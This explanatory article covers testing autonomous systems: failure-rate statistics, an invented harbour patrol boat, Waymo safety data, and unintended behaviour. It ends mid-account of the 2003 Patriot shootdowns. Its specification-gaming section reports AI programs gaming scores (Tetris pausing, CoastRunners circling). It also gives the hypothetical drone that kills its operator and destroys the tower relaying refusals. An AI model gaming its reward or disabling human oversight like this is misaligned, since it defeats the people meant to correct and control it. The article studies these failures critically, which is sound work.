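# Testing for unintended behaviour and testing performance in autonomy programmes

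## Autonomy programmes and how they test

An autonomy programme is an organised effort to develop, test and field a system that chooses its own actions for some period without human control. The system may be a driverless car, a weapon, a warehouse robot or a software agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Before anyone relies on the system, the programme puts it through test and evaluation, in which engineers collect data on it under stated conditions (the test) and judge those data against criteria (the evaluation). Testing has two aims that people easily confuse. Engineers want to measure how well the system does its job and to find out what else it does, including anything that nobody intended or thought to forbid.

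For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, ran a focus group and interviewed practitioners. They found no universal definition of an autonomous system, but the literature and the practitioners shared the core idea that it performs certain tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision. Some interviewees thought the system must also learn from experience and change its own behaviour, while others would include a machine that follows fixed rules, provided it handles situations by itself.

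The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats a system as autonomous when someone delegates a task to it; artificial intelligence is one way the system may carry out that task. The distinction matters to testers because it affects what they need for a test. They can measure an image classifier's accuracy on a bench with no particular use in mind, but to evaluate the aircraft that carries it, they need a mission, an environment and usually other people.

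### Taking the operator away

A ship's designers do not have to foresee everything, because a helmsman can notice that the radar picture looks wrong or slow down for a swimmer. Specifications rarely cover such things. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses (a nonprofit that does research for the US government), lists the trained human in the loop among the traditional sources of evidence that a system is dependable enough to field. The other sources it lists are exhaustive testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that software satisfies a specification), designed experiments, and run-time monitors (programs that watch a system for dangerous states while it operates).

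Autonomy removes the human and weakens many of the other safeguards. A system that perceives and plans for itself has too many possible states for exhaustive testing. In a designed experiment, testers vary a few factors and interpolate between the points they tried. Tate objects that testers of autonomous systems do not know all the factors and cannot assume that behaviour changes smoothly between points. A run-time monitor interacts with the software it checks, so it adds complexity and needs its own tests.

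The Department of Defense considers the lack of continuous operator control a key difficulty in testing autonomous systems. It concludes that when a machine takes physical actions on its own, the burden of safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. They must anticipate situations that a ship's helmsman would have handled, or find them in testing before the public encounters them. Both are difficult because the system can meet conditions that were unknown when it was designed. Song and colleagues give the example of a satellite, which must respond to hazards for years after launch, when human intervention is impractical. They add that a system that keeps learning after deployment may later respond differently to the same input, so earlier test results may no longer describe its behaviour accurately.

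Operator supervision does not prevent every failure, though. Wojton and Porter (2020), in *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, list several cases that show this, including the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Tate goes further and asserts, without detailed justification, that a system which works with humans in real time needs a more sophisticated safety argument than a fully autonomous one. So a programme that takes people out of the loop may remove some sources of error, but it also loses a general means of correcting problems that often worked and that designers had relied on without having to describe it.

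### From requirement to fielding

This invented example, including its numbers, illustrates the stages of a test programme. A port authority wants an uncrewed boat to patrol its harbour at night. It writes a requirement that the boat must complete at least 99% of its transits (single passages along the patrol route) without coming within 50 metres of another vessel.

Writing the requirement is part of testing, or should be. The Department of Defense complains of requirements for autonomous behaviour that are too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable, and wants testers involved while requirements are being drafted. "Keep a safe distance from traffic" would be an untestable requirement. Anyone with a range-finder can check the 50-metre rule, but it leaves out most of what a harbourmaster means by "safe".

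The authority also has to give two descriptions of where and when it will use the boat. The operational domain, which car makers call the "operational design domain", is the set of conditions in which the system is permitted to operate, such as inside the breakwater with visibility above 500 metres and wind below 20 knots. The operational profile is the probability distribution of situations the system is expected to meet in use, for example how often a ferry crosses the route, how often two yachts approach at once, and how often the water is empty. A situation can be well inside the domain and still be rare. A rowing crew out after dusk, for example, may appear in only one transit out of ten thousand.

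The builder's engineers test first, checking software modules one at a time and then running the whole control system in a simulated harbour, where the boat can make thousands of transits overnight without endangering real vessels. Simulation is the only affordable way to test that many situations. Song and colleagues point out that driving cars enough real kilometres to support a statistical claim about safety costs too much and could still miss rare errors. But a simulation provides evidence only about the things it models. Wojton and Porter imagine a system that recognises threats partly by the angle of a gun barrel. If its testers use a simulation with excellent sensor physics in which the barrel angle never varies, they will learn nothing about how that angle affects the system's decisions.

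Developmental testing follows the previous stage or overlaps with it. Testers check whether the design meets its technical requirements while there is still time to change it, and in defence programmes government testers do this work alongside the contractor's own. For the boat, this would include range trials, in which the testers close off a stretch of water, hire other vessels to cross the boat's path on a schedule, fit instruments to everything and keep someone ready to press a stop button. Operational testing comes next, with ordinary port staff in charge and real traffic around the boat, to see whether the port can do its job using the boat. If the results are good enough, the authority fields the boat.

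Testing continues after acceptance because the builder will change the software and the harbour will change too. Programmes used to run these stages in strict sequence. The Department of Defense now prefers a continuum in which the stages overlap and each informs the others, which suits a system whose software changes every few weeks.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system as specified meets people's needs. Surveyors are verifying a boat when they measure its closest approach on 500 transits and compare it with the required 50 metres. If the harbourmaster finds that a boat that meets the specification takes four hours to complete a one-hour patrol because it stops for every buoy, the boat has failed validation, and people need to re-examine the requirement as well as the boat.

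SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, the standard reference for the software profession, defines testing as a form of verification in which engineers run a program to check that it provides "expected behaviors on a finite set of test cases", which they select from a usually infinite range of possible executions. This definition is sensible for a payroll program, but both "expected" and "finite" cause problems when it is applied to the boat.

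### The two questions

A performance test measures how well or how often a system meets its owners' requirements. In a behaviour search, testers set out to find behaviour nobody intended, and count it a success when they find some.

Tate writes that test and evaluation has usually been more about establishing what a system can do than what it won't do. For safety-critical systems the priority is reversed, and he thinks autonomy is more like those systems than like ordinary military equipment. US policy on autonomous weapons also partly addresses what a system won't do, by calling for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from interactions between components and that nobody programmed into any one of them.

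A system can pass a performance test and still behave in ways its designers did not intend. One example is a program that played Tetris, the video game in which blocks pile up until the player loses. When the next block was about to end the game, the program paused it indefinitely. Wojton and Porter classify this as a problem with ill-defined goals. The program would get a perfect score on any test that counted only lost games, because a paused game is never lost. Running more games would not expose the problem if the testers looked only at that count, but a person watching the screen would see it in a few seconds.

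The patrol boat can fail in the same way. Suppose it stops dead in the ferry lane whenever it cannot determine what to do, and the ferries swerve towards the breakwater to avoid it, passing 60 metres away from it. Every such transit counts towards the 99%, so this behaviour may well improve the score.

A little notation brings out another way for trouble to pass. Let *w(s)* be the weight that the operational profile gives to situation *s*, and let *v(s)* be the probability that the boat comes within 50 metres of another vessel in that situation. The overall failure rate is

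*p* = Σ *w(s)* · *v(s)*,

with the sum taken over all situations in the operational domain, and the boat meets its requirement when *p* is at most 0.01. Now suppose that in 4 transits out of 1,000 the boat meets a tug towing a barge on an 80-metre line, and that it takes the tug and the barge for two unrelated vessels and steers through the middle of the gap. It does this every time. That situation has *w* = 0.004 and *v* = 1, so it adds 0.004 to the sum. If the boat fails in 0.2% of all other transits, *p* comes to about 0.006. The boat completes 99.4% of its transits properly and passes, and it will also hit the towline on every occasion it meets one.

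Here the requirement does cover the behaviour, in that each encounter with a tow is recorded as a violation. But an average over the profile gives little weight to rare situations, however bad the behaviour in them. A tester could quickly find the towline by checking what the failed transits in the log had in common, but might never open the log if told to report a percentage.

If the trials happened to include no tows, the testers would have to infer how the system would behave in situations they had not tried from those they had. Testers make such inferences constantly, and Wojton and Porter consider the ability to make them validly the best defence against unintended behaviour. In their example, a vehicle has to stay on the road. Testers vary the contrast between the road and its edge, record how often the vehicle avoids the edge, and fit a curve. But the vehicle may be responding to the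 rise in height at the kerb, and contrast may only happen to accompany kerbs on the test track. The curve would then look convincing but could not predict how the vehicle would behave on a road with a bright painted edge and no kerb. Wojton and Porter conclude that testers need a model of what causes the system's decisions, because a record of good performance does not by itself provide one.

### The same split in software testing

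Software engineers had a version of this argument decades before anyone had to test driverless boats. Meerts and Graham's *The History of Software Testing* dates the separation of testing from debugging to 1957, when Charles Baker of the RAND Corporation distinguished the two in a book review. At a NATO conference in Rome in 1969, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra reportedly said that testing shows the presence of bugs, never their absence. If this is right, it makes little sense to test a program in order to show that it works, because no amount of testing can show that.

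In *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979, Glenford Myers concluded that a tester should assume that a program contains errors and run it with the intent of finding them. His chapter *The Psychology of Testing* takes three definitions of testing that programmers commonly give, including that it establishes confidence that a program does what it is supposed to do, and calls them "upside-down". Myers argues that people are goal-oriented, so someone who hopes to show that a program is sound will drift, without noticing, towards tests that it passes. In the harbour, that tester would book a calm Tuesday night instead of hiring a tug and a barge to look for errors. The third edition (Myers, 2012) therefore counts a test as successful when it finds errors that someone can fix.

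*The growth of software testing* (Gelperin and Hetzel, 1988) presents the two sides of this disagreement as successive periods in the history of testing. It describes a demonstration period from 1957 to 1978, when testers aimed to show that a program met its specification, and a destruction period from 1979, the year of Myers's book, when they aimed to find faults. It then describes periods of evaluation and prevention, as testing extended to the earlier stages of requirements and design.

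The labels are useful, but the older aims did not disappear everywhere when the dates suggest they did. A port authority deciding whether to buy the boat still needs a demonstration, because it needs a failure rate for an ordinary night, which a week of trials with a hired tug will not provide. Defence testers were still mostly working on demonstrations in 2019, if Tate's account that year was right.

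## Testing intended performance

The port authority still needs to know how often the boat fails on an ordinary night. To find out, the testers decide what to record on each transit, run transits like those the boat will make in service, and work out what they can infer about the transits they didn't run.

### From requirement to measure

The harbour requirement is that in at least 99% of transits, the patrol boat must not come within 50 metres of another vessel. To test this, the testers have to decide whether to measure from hull to hull or between GPS antennas, since a ferry's antenna may sit 60 metres behind its bow. They also have to decide whether an aborted transit counts, and how to score a transit in which a yacht motors up to the patrol boat while it lies still. They should settle these questions before the trial, because afterwards they will know which answers make the boat pass.

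Requirements for decisions are harder to write than requirements for distance, which people know how to measure. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", since the tool is an object. If the engineers list the objects to avoid instead, the list will omit any they didn't expect. According to the Department, teams in this position tend either to specify the behaviour in so much detail that the autonomy designer has nothing left to design, or to remove everything that looks untestable and keep a top-level statement with too little detail to design from. The problem arises because the right behaviour in one situation is often wrong in another, and nobody knows every situation the system will face by the time the requirements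 are due.

The harbour authority avoided this by scoring an outcome rather than the boat's decisions. However, the Department warns that reaching the right end state may not be enough, because the way a system does a task can matter to allies and bystanders, and it expects testers to derive further requirements from those concerns. For example, the authority might require that the boat not stop in the ferry lane for more than 30 seconds. Each added requirement makes one more behaviour measurable, but engineers can only write requirements for behaviours they have thought of.

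A requirement can be measurable but impossible to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore calls on testers to check that they could build a workable test programme for each requirement. A requirement can easily fail this check, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Drawing transits from the operational profile

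A failure rate from trials applies to service only if the trials resemble service. The standard way to ensure this is to draw situations at random with the probabilities in the operational profile. If a ferry crosses the route on 30% of service transits, it should cross on about 30% of trial transits. With *x* failures in *n* transits, the proportion *x*/*n* then estimates *p*, the overall failure rate. (Testers who deliberately book more hard cases than the profile would supply have to correct for it before they can quote a rate.)

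In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) count the difficulty of choosing a realistic profile for ordinary software among the main problems with this kind of inference. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) expect the relevant distributions to be unknown for autonomous systems, even when no adversary is involved, because a situation includes the machine's internal state and mission as well as its surroundings. They conclude that statistical sampling will not work.

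This claim seems too strong for a harbour with a year of radar logs or a taxi fleet that records every street it drives. It is much more convincing for a weapon whose opponents will change their tactics once they have seen it. It may also apply to some extent to the harbour, because yachtsmen may behave differently around a boat with nobody on board, and old radar logs would not show that.

The transits should also be independent. Ten transits on one calm night, all behind the same anchored tanker, provide much less evidence than ten transits on ten nights.

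### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the boat makes *n* independent transits and each has the same probability *p* of failure. The probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large and *n* is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, testers rule out any *p* that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

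(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is close to −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to 1%, the authority needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07 clean transits, rounded up to 299.

If the plan allows one failure, the testers add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

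(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

At *p* = 0.01 the smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. The testers have to choose between the plans in advance. If they aim for 299 clean transits but extend the test to 473 after one failure, passing the boat if there are no more, a boat that fails on exactly 1% of transits will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances.

"95% confidence" means that a boat failing on 1% of transits or more would pass the trial at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the boat meets its requirement. How much to trust a particular boat after the trial depends partly on what there was reason to believe about it beforehand. For this reason, Bertolino and Strigini object to using classical confidence levels to judge whether a program is free of faults, since two programs can reach the same confidence level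 although one clearly deserves more trust. They prefer Bayesian inference, which starts from a stated prior probability and updates it on the test results. Someone then has to defend the prior, and a builder and a buyer may disagree about it.

Boats that meet the requirement can also easily fail this plan. A boat that fails on 0.5% of transits, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of making 299 clean transits in a row. The boat that steers between a tug and its barge, with an overall failure rate of about 0.6%, has about a one in six chance. A longer trial that tolerates a few failures would pass compliant boats more reliably, including this one.

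All this assumes that the testers notice every failure. The test oracle is the means of judging whether an observed behaviour is acceptable, in this case a range-finder and a rule about 50 metres. If the oracle misses one violation in ten, the authority needs 332 clean transits to support the same claim.

### Covering conditions with few runs

A random sample may include few or no examples of a rare condition. If tows appear on 0.4% of transits, there is about a 30% chance that a sample of 299 transits will include none. Testers who want to know how particular conditions affect the boat therefore arrange those conditions themselves.

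In a designed experiment, testers choose factors, such as wind and visibility, give each a few settings, and run a planned set of combinations. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because three factors with two settings each take 8 runs, but ten take 1,024. So testers run a balanced fraction of the combinations. This table gives an invented example with three factors in four runs.

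| Run | Visibility | Wind | Crossing vessel | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Light | Ferry | 90 m |
| 2 | Clear | Strong | Yacht | 75 m |
| 3 | Haze | Light | Yacht | 70 m |
| 4 | Haze | Strong | Ferry | 55 m |

The clear runs average 82.5 metres and the hazy ones 62.5, so haze reduces the distance by about 20 metres. The same comparison shows a reduction of 15 metres for strong wind and no difference between vessel types. Four runs are enough for all three comparisons because each run is used in every one. However, the four results could look exactly the same if ferries really do bring the boat closer but a joint effect of haze and wind cancels this out. Testers need the other four runs to separate those explanations. They should also repeat runs and randomise their order, so that they do not mistake chance or a turning tide for an effect.

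Combinatorial testing uses similar tables, but mainly to find out whether each run passes. Testers choose runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, because they expect most failures to depend on only one or two conditions. The table above covers every pair, and for ten factors with two settings each, six runs are enough. But no run in the table has a yacht crossing in both haze and strong wind. If the boat loses sight of yachts only when both are present, testers will miss the failure unless they cover every triple, which for three factors means running all eight combinations.

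Neither method alone gives the failure rate in service, because the table weights a hazy, windy night the same as a clear, calm one.

The sources disagree about how much designed experiments can achieve in an autonomy programme. Sparrow and colleagues consider the space of possible states too complex and nonlinear for such experiments to guarantee adequate coverage, which is close to Tate's objection about unknown factors. The Department of Defense still recommends them. It advises testers to break the system into parts such as perception and planning, list the inputs and outputs of each, build a test matrix from the list, and revise it as results come in. Where a simulation has too many inputs to explore directly, testers can fit simpler surrogate models to its parts and check the predictions against live runs. This is sensible advice for the factors on the list, but it does not help with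 a factor that nobody listed, so it does not provide the guarantee that Sparrow and colleagues say is missing.

### When the required failure rate is very low

Because the limit is about 3/*n*, each extra nine in the requirement multiplies the number of transits needed by ten. A requirement of 99.9% takes 2,995 clean transits. If the authority demanded no more than one collision in ten million transits, it would need about 30 million clean transits.

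Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through this problem at NASA for systems such as flight controls. A common requirement in that field is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait over 1.1 million years, on average, for its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli remark that budgets rarely allow more than ten. A test with acceptable error rates needs three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

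Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried one on an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six fixes. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

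They also rejected the argument that several separately written versions of a program, voting on each output, must be far more reliable than any one of them. That argument depends on the versions failing independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Even with a better set of versions, testers could rule out rare joint failures only by running the same impossibly long test.

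Later writers have mostly accepted the conclusion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". A hundred computers that each simulated 10,000 transits a night would complete 30 million in a month, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated harbour. Someone would still have to show that the real harbour produces the same failures. Safety engineers in other fields rely on argument instead. Sparrow and colleagues point out that armed forces rely on analysis when they field explosives with a claimed chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million, because no one could verify that figure by testing.

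Cars do not need to be as reliable as flight controls to match human drivers, but the numbers are still discouraging. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure bound to them. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, a manufacturer that wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

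miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are better takes far longer. If they really were 20% safer than human drivers, the manufacturer would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, and the same fleet would be on the road for some 500 years. Less serious events are more common and so need less driving: 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply drive their way to safety before putting cars on sale.

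### What driverless fleets have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with trained operators on board. Waymo, which took over Google's project, reports totals for five American metropolitan areas that add up to 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

That is close to 275 million, but those miles included a fatal crash. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car struck him. The account does not blame the Waymo, but the human death rate includes people killed in crashes that were someone else's fault, so a fair comparison has to include his death. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The benchmark of 1.09 also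 covers every kind of American road, while Waymo's cars have mostly driven in cities. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much better. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96% and also reports 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

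In its own more recent figures, Waymo also reports a reduction, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries (55 fewer) over the 271 million miles. That implies about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, so any doubts have to be about the estimate for human drivers.

Waymo has to report any contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers often do not report minor crashes, so the company raises the human injury figures to compensate. Clubic puts the correction at 32%. Without it, Waymo's claimed 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to a still large reduction of roughly three quarters. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suspect that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, since the average human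 drives an older car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published its own analysis in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the analysis found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Taken together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than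 human drivers on the streets where they operate, but they don't cover other companies' cars.

### What a pass leaves open

An average can hide large differences between places. Clubic reports that in the Institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the benchmark does not adjust for time of day and that the cities have practically no snow. These rates are therefore no basis for predicting how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

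In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Tucson.com reported that federal data showed no incident in Phoenix connected with freeway construction. Anyone watching only the Phoenix crash figures would have missed a problem serious enough to stop the service.

The federal reporting order defines a crash as physical contact with a vehicle, a person or property, so crash figures leave out a car that stops in the middle of a junction and holds up an ambulance without hitting anything. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued, as Infobae reports, that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. His complaint is partly about motive, but crash figures omit incidents without contact even when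 a company has the best intentions. Driving more miles makes the crash rate more precise but doesn't change which incidents it counts.

A pass also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a safety engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's reasoning but stresses that it assumes neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. Waymo's 271 million miles go back to 2019, and the cars' software has changed in that time. For highly critical software, Bertolino and Strigini hold that the count of runs without failure must return to zero after a fault is fixed, because fixes improve programs on average but nobody can be sure that a particular fix has.

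Few autonomy programmes could follow that rule. If the patrol boat makes ten trial transits a night, 299 take a month, so a builder who releases new software every two weeks would never finish a trial. Programmes usually rely on regression tests, which engineers repeat after each change to check that earlier results still hold, and on an argument that the change could not have affected anything else. That argument is easier to make for a new radio driver than for a retrained neural network.

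The boat's failure rate can also change without any change to its software. Suppose construction begins on a new pier and the share of transits with tows rises from 0.4% to 1.5%. The boat still fails every time it meets a tow and on 0.2% of other transits, so its failure rate rises from about 0.6% to 1.7%, well over the limit. If the testers kept their results by situation, they can quickly recalculate the failure rate with the new tow frequency, but if they kept only the overall percentage, they will have to run the trial again.

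## What counts as unintended behaviour

The harbour authority scores a pass 49 metres from a ferry the same as steering between a tug and its barge. It can accept an occasional 49-metre pass, but it would not keep a boat that runs into towlines.

Unintended behaviour is behaviour that the people responsible for a system would reject, whether or not a written requirement forbids it. It counts even if they have never thought about it. The harbourmaster may have no opinion on towlines, but he will object when a tester shows him a recording of the boat hitting one.

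This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "unintended". Suppose the boat slows down near moored yachts, although nobody programmed it to, and the harbourmaster is pleased. A tester would not report this as unintended behaviour, because nobody rejects it. "Unwanted" would arguably be a better word.

### Faults, misuse, attacks and surprises

A boat that takes 70 minutes to complete a 60-minute patrol has a performance shortfall. It does the right kind of thing, but not well enough. A shortfall in safe transits means the overall failure rate *p* is above its limit, whereas unintended behaviour can be present even when *p* is within the limit, as with the towline.

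A component fault occurs when a part fails to do its job, such as when a radar stops working. If the boat detects the failure and returns to its berth, there is no unintended behaviour. The boat can also behave in unintended ways when every part is working.

It is hard to say what "the fault" in a piece of software is. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) points out that programmers change the code until a failure goes away, then call whatever they changed the fault. Many other changes would have had the same effect, and a different team might have chosen one of them. Agreement is hardest when the code lacks something it needed. The paper therefore uses failure regions. In an autonomy programme, a failure region is a set of situations in which the system misbehaves and which one design change would remove. If training an autonomous boat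 to recognise towing lights would stop it hitting towlines, all the encounters in which it hits one belong to the same failure region. The region still depends on which change the engineers have in mind, but they can at least list the situations in it.

Operator misuse ordinarily means using a system against its instructions, as when a port clerk sends the boat out in a 35-knot wind. Human factors specialists also use the word for less blameworthy behaviour. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of an air-defence missile system, uses "automation misuse" to mean unwarranted reliance on automation, and describes operators who relied on it because the army had trained them to. Where designers can expect that kind of misuse, testers should treat the machine and its operator as one system.

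In an attack, someone causes the misbehaviour on purpose. A smuggler might, for example, broadcast false ship positions to lure the boat away. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, expect future autonomous systems to face more attacks, including systematic searches for ways to produce undesired behaviour. An attacker who searches this way does much the same work as a tester running a behaviour search, but doesn't report the results.

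Emergent behaviour, which comes from components interacting, may be harmless or useful. Two patrol boats that each avoid other traffic might settle on opposite sides of the harbour and cover it better than planned. They might instead block each other in the entrance. Only the blocking would be unintended behaviour. Much unintended behaviour isn't emergent, such as misreading knots as kilometres per hour.

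Fault, misuse and attack are causes, while "unintended" is a verdict on the behaviour that results. One incident can therefore involve all of them.

### What a specification permits

Frankl and colleagues treat a specification *S* as a set of ordered pairs (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is an input and *y* an output that the specification allows for it. A program that produces output *P*(*x*) meets the specification at *x* when

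if *x* appears in *S*, then (*x*, *P*(*x*)) is in *S*.

If an input appears in no pair, the program meets the condition whatever it does, even if it prints nonsense or runs forever. Real-time systems fit this scheme, somewhat artificially, if *x* stands for the whole sequence of inputs received since a standard starting state. For the boat, *x* would be everything its sensors had picked up since it left its berth, and *y* would be everything it had done in that time.

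Engineers can often close the gaps in an ordinary specification by requiring an error message for every input they didn't list. A payroll program, for example, can print "invalid hours" and wait for a clerk. An autonomous boat has no equivalent response, because stopping is also an action, and ferries have to swerve around a stopped boat.

Engineers can also write general rules. "Never come within 50 metres of another vessel" covers tugs and barges without naming them. But general rules have exceptions and can conflict. Harel and colleagues give the example of a valet-parking robot, whose customers might reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left in a car or a pet asleep underneath one, and what it would do next. Developers will fail to foresee many such conditions. They will foresee others but lack a language precise enough to describe them. They will be able to describe some but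 won't know what instruction to give. Better documentation would not help in that last case, because the people responsible have not yet decided what they want.

Let *A* be the set of pairs that the responsible people would accept if someone showed them the behaviour. Nobody has written *A* down, unlike *S*. Behaviour *y* in situation *x* is unintended when (*x*, *y*) is outside *A*. Comparing *S* and *A* gives these possibilities, with invented examples from the harbour.

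| Case | Relation to the two sets | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule | *S* covers *x*, but the pair is outside both *S* and *A* | Steers between a tug and its barge |
| Missing rule | *S* does not cover *x*, and the pair is outside *A* | Passes a swimmer at full speed, when the requirement covers only vessels |
| Rule met, behaviour rejected | The pair is in *S* but outside *A* | Stops dead in the ferry lane, so that ferries swerve and pass at 60 metres |
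| Rule broken, behaviour accepted | *S* covers *x* and the pair is outside *S*, but in *A* | Approaches a sinking yacht to drop a life raft |

In the life raft case, the boat breaks the requirement, but its behaviour isn't unintended. A tester who checks the boat only against *S* can find broken rules but will miss the problems in the swimmer and blocked ferry lane cases. To catch those, the tester needs a test oracle that can also evaluate behaviour that the requirements omit or state incorrectly.

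### Specification gaming

Training or tuning a system to score well on a rule can lead it to meet the rule in a way that the people who wrote the rule would reject. Engineers call this specification gaming. The Tetris program that paused the game forever is one example.

Researchers at OpenAI described another case in 2016. They had trained a program by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so the researchers assumed that a high score would mean racing well. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it turned in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored higher on average than human players. The program performed very well by the researchers' chosen measure,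 and further training on that measure did nothing to encourage racing.

The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a drone in a simulation. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower used to send the refusals. News outlets reported the story as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that it was a "thought experiment", and that the Air Force had never run it.

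The story illustrates how a scoring rule can go wrong. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids four of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 60, while one that first kills the operator scores 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the second score to 50, so obeying becomes the better choice. But the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower, which carries no penalty. Penalising each such action separately doesn't remove the reason for it, which is that forbidden strikes still earn points.

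The story of a drone that kills its operator doesn't show whether a training run would produce such a drone, or how often. A program trained by trial and error learns from the actions available in its simulation, so someone would have had to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy. The story also assumes that the drone may fire unless someone forbids it. If the drone could fire only after receiving approval, killing the operator would gain it nothing.

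### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, doesn't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

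One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that as the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply, and the crew fired.

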